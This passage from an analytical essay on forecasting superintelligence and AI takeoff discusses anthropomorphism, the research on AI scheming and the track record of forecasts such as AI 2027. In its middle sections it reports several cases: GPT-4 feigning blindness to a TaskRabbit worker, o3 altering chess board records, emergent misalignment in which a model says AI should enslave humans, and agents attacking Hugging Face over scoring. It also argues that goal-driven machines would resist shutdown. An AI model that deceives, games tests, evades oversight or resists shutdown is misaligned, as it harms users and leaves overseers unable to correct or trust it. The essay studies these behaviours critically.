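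Yudkowsky's explanation is that we predict other people by putting ourselves in their place, which works because human minds are built alike. Sexual reproduction keeps them alike. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would have the complete set, so natural selection could rarely favour it. Complicated machinery, such as whatever produces fear and anger, can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has it. A stranger from another continent feels fear much as you do. A mind that engineers design from scratch need not feel it at all, but your brain will still produce a guess about its feelings.

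Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, some of which showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, he adds that the aliens never went after men in torn shirts. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that the alien would notice too. He probably never reasoned that all minds find women attractive.

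People may keep making the error even after it is pointed out. Yudkowsky imagines the artist replying that an intelligent alien would soon see that skin is nicer than shell, and would redesign itself to prefer skin. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to want to like skin. People make the same mistake when they argue that a superintelligence built to serve would come to see that freedom is better. They assume that a machine without the human preference for freedom would want to acquire it.

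Biologists once made this kind of mistake about natural selection. Well into the 1960s, many expected it to produce results that people would approve of, such as animals that have fewer young when food is short, for the good of the group. In the 1970s Michael Wade bred flour beetles and repeatedly kept the groups with the fewest adults. This selection produced smaller populations, but partly because the beetles ate more of their own young, a method few people would have chosen.

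### From "could" to "would"

A forecaster can also assume a motive without picturing the machine as a person. Yudkowsky calls one version of this the fallacy of the giant cheesecake. Someone might argue that making a larger cheesecake takes more intelligence, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and therefore the future will be full of them. The argument moves from what the machine could do to what it will do without establishing that it would have a motive to do it.

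The people in his serious examples also assume that an AI will do what it is able to do. One argues that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. Another argues that we should build one because it could save millions of lives. A third expects people to have nothing left to do, because AI could do every job better.

Making the assumption explicit can greatly change a forecast. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 90% chance of being able to eradicate malaria, and a 20% chance of trying if it is able. The chance that it is able and tries is then 18%, but a forecaster who forgets about motive will say 90%.

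Yudkowsky objected to arguments that give no reason to think a machine would do what it is able to do. In a comment published with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen read this objection too broadly, as applying to anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome. Someone who argues that most goals would lead a machine to gather resources has given a reason, even if the argument turns out to be wrong.

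Yudkowsky admitted that his remedy is somewhat anthropomorphic, because it treats ability and motive as separate parts of every mind. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without any motives. He therefore preferred the term *optimization process*, which he defined as a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. We can then ask which outcomes a machine steers towards without first deciding whether it has desires.

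### Why revolt is not a law of intelligence

In the 1998 comment that introduced his track hypothesis, Bostrom called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" and choose some worthier goal. He wrote that such a tendency is at most a law of human psychology, and he doubted even that. A superintelligence need not have a human psychology. His example was a superintelligence whose only goal is to make park benches.

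Bostrom's machine has only one motive, to make benches. Many readers feel that such a powerful mind would get bored and look for something more worthwhile, but boredom and the desire for a worthwhile life are also motives, and the machine has neither. If it considered giving up benches, it would predict that this leads to fewer benches, so it would keep making them.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski rejects this kind of example in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and a machine built to maximise paper clips would probably spend its time writing poems about them. He also describes a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did little but lie around playing *World of Warcraft*.

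The roommate shows that a highly intelligent person needn't be ambitious. This fits Bostrom's argument as well as Cegłowski's, since both imply that we can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence. But writing poems and lying around are human behaviors too, so Cegłowski has replaced an ambitious human character with an idle one. He may still be right that real machines will have several motives at once. The program that learned to collect keys as well as open chests is a small example.

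Bostrom's bench-making machine, like machines with many other goals, would still have a reason to stop its owners from switching it off. An observer might mistake this for pride, but a proud machine might accept an apology or a share of power, while the bench-maker would want these only as a means to more benches. It would willingly serve people for centuries if that was the way to make the most benches.

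Even people who expect AI to destroy humanity can reject the idea that it would do so out of revenge. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The supplement rejects the argument that AIs will resent their unpaid work and turn on us, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the mental machinery that makes humans vengeful. Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about indifference, and expect a machine to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

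### The charge of magic

Cegłowski's main complaint was that believers in superintelligence overestimate what intelligence can do. He said they imagine something with all the attributes of God, which knows everything, can do anything, and is either benevolent or the Devil. Sandberg had already compared some talk of the Singularity to religion, but his concern was that such talk ended discussion.

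He asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. However well Hawking understood cats, he couldn't talk one into it. Einstein could have forced a cat in, but his intelligence wouldn't have helped. Even large groups of people can lose to less intelligent creatures. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill the emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up.

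These examples support his argument less than they seem to. Most cat owners get their cats to the vet, often by putting food in the carrier or wrapping the cat in a towel. After the soldiers failed, the Australian authorities relied on bounties, and hunters claimed more than 50,000 bounties in six months of 1934. In both cases the obvious method failed, and people found another that the animal could not have anticipated.

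Cegłowski's better argument was that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation as much as to individual minds. He said that if you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, it would take centuries before they could make microchips again. They would know what to build but have no mines, factories or suppliers. This counts heavily against any story in which a machine thinks hard and new technology appears. It counts for less if people connect the machine to the existing economy, where it could order parts and pay somebody to assemble them.

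Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a similar charge about science (Kelly, 2017). He called the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything published and thinking about it. Researchers need new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

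Kelly argued that simulations would help only up to a point, because a simulation must leave something out to run faster than the thing it represents. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He accepted that AI would speed up science considerably, partly by asking questions no human would ask, but he saw no reason to expect instant discoveries.

Kelly is right that thinking can't make a cell age faster, but it can reduce the number of experiments needed. If one of 1,024 compounds kills a parasite, and a laboratory can run only one month-long test at a time, testing the compounds individually could take 85 years. If researchers can instead test half of the remaining candidates together, each result halves the list, and the search takes only ten months. Real compounds often interfere with one another in mixtures, so the gain would usually be smaller.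 How much a superintelligence could speed up biology depends partly on how many such shortcuts exist, which nobody knows.

He went too far when he wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Physicists had all the facts they needed for the no-cloning theorem half a century before anyone noticed it. Astronomers reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915. Simulations can also often leave things out without harm. An astronomer can almost instantly calculate where Jupiter will be in a hundred years, because the calculation can ignore the planet's storms.

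Kelly also thought that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any person. This is a fair objection to ranking all minds on a single scale. But a machine could still exceed the best people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, even if it were worse than a squirrel at finding acorns. Because intelligence has many dimensions, though, progress is less likely to be equally fast in all of them.

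### Unforeseen methods still have costs

Those accused of believing in magic can reply that we should expect a more intelligent opponent to use methods we haven't thought of. Yudkowsky mocks the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and an observer who compared them with lions on those traits would not have predicted tanks. Finding that every known way for a machine to escape is blocked therefore doesn't rule out an unknown one, as the air conditioner example illustrates.

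Cegłowski imagined sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who was a serious alchemist. Newton would learn that people can turn base metals into gold, though the gold is radioactive. He would also read about a metal that never existed on Earth, and that two handfuls of it can blow up a city if brought together fast enough. All this would sound like magic to him. Cegłowski wanted to show how little we may understand about minds, but his example also suggests that we can't dismiss a claim about future technology just because it sounds magical.

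We can't accept it for that reason either. Newton's contemporaries told many stories about miraculous powders and cures, and nearly all of them were false. The true ones still required resources and had limits. To make the first atomic bombs, the United States had to build enormous factories and employ more than 100,000 people. A forecaster can expect an unforeseen method and still ask what materials, labour and time it would need.

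### Three questions to ask of a forecast

Three questions help distinguish a reasonable expectation of surprise from a belief in magic. What goal does the machine have in the forecast? What is the main bottleneck, and why would the machine get past it? What outcome does the forecast rule out? A forecast doesn't have to specify the machine's exact method, because nobody could have specified Deep Blue's moves in advance.

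| Claim | Goal | Bottleneck | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence will find a way to do anything | None given | None admitted | None |
| A superintelligence will end human ageing within a week | Assumed | Ignored, though treatments take time to work in the body | People still ageing a week later |
| A much stronger chess program will beat a weaker one | To win | The weaker program's skill | A long run of defeats |
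| A machine that maximises benches will resist being switched off | To make benches | Its owners' control of the switch | Accepting a shutdown that it could cheaply prevent |

The claim about ageing rules out an outcome, so events could show that it is false. But it doesn't explain how anyone would learn within a week that a treatment works over decades. The chess claim answers all three questions without mentioning any moves. The claim about benches also answers all three, but that doesn't make it true of any real machine, since people may never build one with that goal.

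A claim that fails the test could still be right, but its author has given us no reason to prefer it to rival claims. Forecasts also have to meet a higher standard than precautions. A bank can keep less cash in its vault without knowing what trick thieves will use next year. Similarly, a laboratory can limit an AI's access to guard against methods nobody has thought of, but it can't use the same ignorance to predict that the AI will escape.

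### The opposite error

It is also a mistake to assume that machines must be the opposite of people. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* uses "mechanomorphism" for the habit of thinking that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and blind to consequences. Writers who turn the genie that grants wishes too literally into a computer often portray it this way, and it wrecks the world because it never understood what its owner meant. A machine skilled enough to do that much damage would probably understand the instruction very well, though it might not act on the intended meaning.

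In 1989 Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence includes intuition and imagination. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a move he called "wonderful and extremely human". He had expected a computer to play like a person without intuition. Deep Blue had no such intuition, but it searched so many positions that it found some of the moves an intuitive player would choose. Deep Blue beat him in a match the following year.

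Some stories make both mistakes. In *The Matrix*, the machines are cold and logical and therefore find human emotion disgusting, even though disgust is itself an emotion. Yudkowsky points out that when the program Agent Smith finally says what he thinks of humanity, his face shows the universal human expression of disgust.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, but this argument is weaker for today's language models. It may be true of all possible designs, but engineers trained these models to continue text from an enormous body of human writing, which is full of pride, jealousy and revenge, and then to act as helpful assistants. We should expect such a model to produce human-like behaviour, including some of the bad kind. Expecting this isn't anthropomorphism, because we have evidence about where the behaviour would come from.

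### What ape-language research suggests about scheming

It is harder to tell what the behaviour means. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines reports that AI models were "scheming", or secretly and strategically pursuing goals that their developers didn't want. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It takes the idea of scheming seriously, partly because people scheme constantly and write about it, so models could copy their strategies.

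The researchers compared this work with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many scientists thought that conversation with apes was close. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to converse with his own chimpanzee, Nim, then recorded and analyzed Nim's sessions and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting many of the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. Most of the funding for such research soon ended.

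Summerfield and colleagues criticized the research on scheming for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing the results in exaggerated terms.

In the best-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In another study, models playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the record of the board. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as an accident. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, and these may just have been bad moves.

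To show why theory matters, the researchers considered tests in which a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down. If the model sometimes keeps working, that sounds alarming. They suggested also giving it conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as often, the tests would be better evidence of how models handle contradictory instructions than of a wish to survive.

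This is a good control, though it wouldn't settle every question. A model that disables its own off switch is dangerous even if it is only confused, unlike one that wavers between desserts. An engineer trying to prevent the damage needs to know how often it happens. A forecaster also needs to know why, because a merely confused model may improve with clearer instructions, while one protecting a goal may just get better at hiding it.

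### The characters that models adopt

Summerfield and colleagues also questioned whether words such as "pretending" can apply to language models. A person who pretends keeps a real identity behind the false one, but a model can take on any number of roles and may have no identity of its own. They compared the model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. We can learn little from the performance about the actor's own desires or offstage behavior.

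Comparing a model to an actor is helpful as long as the model only produces text. An actor who robs a bank on stage gets no money because the bank isn't real, but a model with access to a real bank account may empty it while playing a thief.

A role that a model learns in one setting can also carry over into others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The effect disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a request from a computer-security class.

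The code was equally unsafe in both cases, so the flaws alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that the original examples trained the model to play the sort of character who would deceive a user. Researchers at OpenAI later found support for this. They identified a pattern of activity in the model that was strongest when the model processed quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better.

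In 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues studied the helpful character that several other models usually play. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked how closely each model kept to that character. When they pushed the activity along this direction, away from the character, the models became more willing to take on other identities.

These results give forecasters a limited reason to use human characters as a guide to AI behavior. If a model has learned to act like a resentful employee, what we know about resentful employees may help predict what it does next. But that prediction could fail if further training replaces the character. Human characters are also a weaker guide to a superintelligence that learns mostly from its own experiments, since human writing would have less influence on how it behaves.

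Even with systems trained on human text, an ordinary explanation may fit better than a dramatic one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face that July, they seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the test they were taking was scored. That motive is much duller than the desire for freedom or revenge we would expect from a story about a proud machine, but it was enough to lead to an attack on a real company.

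That explanation also answers the three questions well. The goal was presumably a passing score, and the bottleneck was the agents' ignorance of how the scoring worked. If the explanation is right, agents that already know the scoring rules should attempt such an attack much less often. Researchers could test this in a closed copy of the environment by giving the rules to half of the agents and comparing how often each group tries to break in.

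## How detailed visions of an AI takeoff have fared

Even a carefully argued forecast can be wrong, so it helps to know how earlier ones have done. Vinge's is a good place to start because he dated it. In March 1993, he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He added a window of 2005 to 2030 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

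The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model could answer questions about law and biology, but it plainly wasn't a superhuman mind. Vinge was right about the early end of his wider window, though few people in 1993 would have disagreed. That window has about four years left. In November 2026, even forecasters who expected very fast progress thought that an AI able to replace a leading company's research staff was at least some months away.

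Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might do so much computing that hardware was ten billion times too weak. If they were right, Vinge expected that hardware progress would start levelling off in the early 2000s and that no machine would ever "wake up". Clock speeds did stall around 2005, but manufacturers kept adding computing power by running more processors in parallel, so the sign he had told people to watch for was ambiguous.

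Anyone judging Vinge's forecast in 2030 will also have to decide what "greater than human" means, because one of his routes to it was people linked to computers. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. To compare these, Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey of experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for a lesser or superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

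Rules like these make comparison possible, but they lose information. They would reduce Vinge's window to the year 2017, and a grader looking only at that year would call his prediction a failure.

The predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years, so most of them must be wrong. About a third were 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important but late enough that a wrong prediction wouldn't embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for this. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

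Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed. They had apparently read a column headed "expert authority" as a record of who was an expert, when it recorded how people had reached their predictions. This separated experts who offered an intuition from experts who offered a model, and Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

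Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual field. Among researchers working on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The groups were small, but their predictions do seem to differ.

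The difference could reflect knowledge or temperament. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. It guesses that, overall, AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. This seems a fairer reading of the data than Armstrong and Sotala's. They had also noted that 15 predictions whose dates had passed resembled the rest. But only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012, so we can learn little about the others from the resemblance.

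### Which predictions anyone can check

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count any claim as a prediction if believing it would change what we expect to observe. They sort AI predictions into four kinds, which differ in when events can test them.

| Kind of prediction | Example | When someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Date or outcome | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | When the date arrives |
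| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to copy and run, it will cause mass unemployment | Only if the condition comes about |
| Plan | Scanning a brain and simulating it will produce an AI | Only if somebody carries out the plan |
| General claim | Nobody can build an AI without a new theory of knowledge | A counterexample could refute it, but waiting can't prove it |

Vinge's general claim that the future becomes unknowable after superintelligence is hard to test. A correct prediction about that future would refute it, but only someone living after superintelligence could confirm the prediction.

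Dated predictions are easier to score, but the result still depends heavily on who judges them. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in randomised order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers judged about 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. In assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108, or 94%.

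A score of 42% is quite good for specific claims made ten years ahead. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserved more trust than his personal judgement. People become good at a kind of judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, which someone predicting AI for 2045 cannot do.

Credentials have also been a poor guide to whose predictions prove accurate. In 1955 four highly qualified scientists proposed that ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted that the field's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. He was largely right, but he also wrongly suggested that digital computers might be near the limit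 of what they could do.

### Why a detailed story is hard to get right

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely, because it comes true only if every step happens. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 0.11.

The steps of a real scenario are seldom independent. A company that has automated its programming, for example, is more likely to speed up its research. If the first of ten steps has a probability of 0.8 and each later step has a probability of 0.95 given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a probability of about 0.50. Critics can also misuse the arithmetic by splitting one development into many small steps and ignoring other routes to the same outcome. If five incompatible scenarios each have a probability of 0.11 and all end with machines in control, that outcome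 has a probability of at least 0.55.

Readers tend to make the opposite mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events can't happen unless relations are suspended. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story seem more plausible.

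So a vivid scenario is usually less likely than it feels, but people can use one without believing it. Vinge used scenarios to find symptoms to watch for. Besides the turn to biological methods in software, he named two more in 1998. If the Singularity was coming, he expected the most effective research organisations to no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. He also expected lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving from one sector to another. People can look for both signs without accepting any particular story of what follows. Writing out a scenario also makes the writer spell out the intermediate steps, where other people can find the weak assumptions.

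### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known modern attempt to describe an AI takeoff in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote its content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the text livelier. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo had foreseen American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

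The team wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing an ending in which companies and countries race ahead, they wrote a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, anyone who finds an error can claim $100, and anyone who writes a high-quality alternative scenario can claim $2,500.

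The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI assistants can do tasks such as ordering a burrito but are too unreliable to catch on, while coding agents begin to change programming with little public notice. By early 2026, AI is making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. In January 2027, AI triples the pace of that progress. By April, OpenBrain has a superhuman AI programmer, and China has stolen a copy. During 2027, the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. In one of the story's two endings, they kill everyone by the mid-2030s.

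The year in the title was the team's *modal* year, the single most likely one, but many readers took it as the date by which the team expected all this to happen. The team's medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, with the other 50% spread thinly over later decades. 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that superhuman AI won't arrive that year.

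### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027*'s outline of 2025 held up well. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) notes that Perplexity and OpenAI launched web browsers with built-in agents and struggled to attract users, while agents for coding and research improved enormously. *AI 2027* had described this pattern, though it was written in the spring about the following summer.

They also expected agents in mid-2025 to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real faults in software. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that the best scores were 80% in August and 82% at the end of September, and it calls the prediction remarkably close. That is true in percentage points, but the forecast looked only four or five months ahead, so a delay of even one month was at least a fifth of the forecast period. At the end of September, the models still hadn't reached 85%.

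The team's own grading covers many more measures. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The team later revised this to "more like 75%", and in August 2026 they put it at 70 to 90%. Two years of the scenario's events would take 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%. OpenBrain's superhuman programmer would then arrive in about May 2028 or December 2027, respectively, instead of April 2027.

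Unlike Kurzweil, the team marked themselves down. Still, a single percentage depends on how the graders combine measures that moved at very different paces. If three measures moved at 120%, 80% and 10% of the predicted pace, their mean is 70% and their median is 80%. AI companies' revenue has run ahead of the scenario. The estimated boost to programmers' speed scored very low, mostly because the team had revised their estimate of the initial boost.

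The percentage also leaves out predictions that aren't numerical. In the scenario, the Chinese government commits fully to AI in mid-2026 and starts to merge the country's best researchers into one collective. Revenue figures and test scores can't show whether the team understands how governments behave.

### Forecasts that keep moving

The team has changed its dates a great deal since publication. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of an article in *The Guardian*, reports that within a year of publication, the team had come to expect AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Its August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier.

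On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

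They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. The team calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

That lead depends on a very uncertain figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. *AI 2027* has algorithms progressing 50% faster in early 2026 and treats them as about half of all progress, so overall progress is about 25% faster. At the low end of METR's range, then, reality would be well behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very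 unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

The team deserves credit for changing its forecast when the evidence changed. But its central estimate moved later by several years and then back again within about a year, so users of the forecast should allow for more movement.

Other visions with specific dates have a mixed record. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027 in an essay called *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade away. Bolder short-term claims did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance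 that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and the same review records that none did.

Some predictions are so vague that graders have to make them more precise before assessing them. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first works out what would count, then gives it a probability of about 6%. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also predicted what would happen along the way, because others could then have seen before the deadline that the forecast was going wrong.

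### Objections to the method

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, made a more specific criticism. According to Antena 3, he thinks AI would need many more practical skills to deal with the messy real world, and that the world's enormous inertia will delay any complete change in society. His argument resembles the view of AI as a normal technology. It is a strong objection to the scenario's picture of the wider economy, but a weaker one to the part set inside one company's laboratory.

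A more technical objection is that the team relied heavily on the growth of METR's time horizon for AI tasks to choose its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long the horizon must be before AI can replace programmers, or whether any finite length is enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon will start doubling faster.

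A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, AI will reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's work, in 44 months. If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time needed for *n* doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

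AI can then do tasks requiring a year of work after about 27 months, and a century of work after about 34. After 40 months the formula gives an infinite horizon, and would even if AI could do only one-second tasks today. The two curves are only about five weeks apart after three doublings, so with noisy measurements, forecasters could argue for a long time about which one they were on.

In the August update the team therefore added other methods. Their favourite is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the team extrapolates from how quickly that gain doubles. Three doublings would raise it to 4, so programmers would work five times as fast. The speed-up is closer to what the team wants to measure, but they still have to decide how large it must be before AI can replace the programmers.

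### Where the grading stops

All of this evidence concerns the period before superintelligence, because nobody can yet grade forecasts of what comes after. Even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would mainly show that the team had extended existing trends well. They say they based their forecasts for those years on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and that their uncertainty grows substantially once AI begins to speed up its own development.

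They have run their tabletop exercise more than 30 times, always starting from the scenario's April 2027, which they call the last point that feels anywhere close to "a robust prediction". Most runs end with superintelligence, but the outcomes otherwise vary widely. In some, governments do nothing and power passes to the leading company. In others, the AI has goals nobody intended, or China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

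The players are people guessing what other people would do, so the exercises don't measure how likely each ending is. They do suggest that even someone who knew exactly how things stood in April 2027 would find it hard to predict which ending would follow. The team's two published endings also start from nearly the same premises. The team calls its task impossible but still worth attempting, and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go.

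### Panels of forecasters

Another approach is to ask a large panel for probabilities instead of relying on one team's story. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In a tournament the institute began in 2022, both groups put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 10%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

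Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that did so on some benchmarks, although it concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much as a result. A panel that underestimated progress in one period could overcorrect in the next, so adding a fixed amount to expert forecasts isn't a reliable correction.

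Even perfect benchmark forecasts would not settle when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected it before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but it points out that someone can expect very rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they think the tests measure the wrong things. Two people who disagree about the timing could therefore agree about every score in 2027.

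### Preparing for problems instead of a story

A planner who distrusts any single scenario can look for problems that would arise in many of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, takes this approach. It starts from the premise that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

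The paper estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, and AI's efficiency about tenfold. Together, these would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI and human researchers contributed equally today, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large in a year. Technology would advance by less than that, and the paper predicts smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

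The paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten years to show what such a decade would be like. In this compressed history, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think or act any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

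The paper calls developments "grand challenges" if they would force important decisions that are hard to reverse. They include an AI takeover, a takeover by whoever controls the AI, new weapons, the rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. The paper doesn't say in what order they would come.

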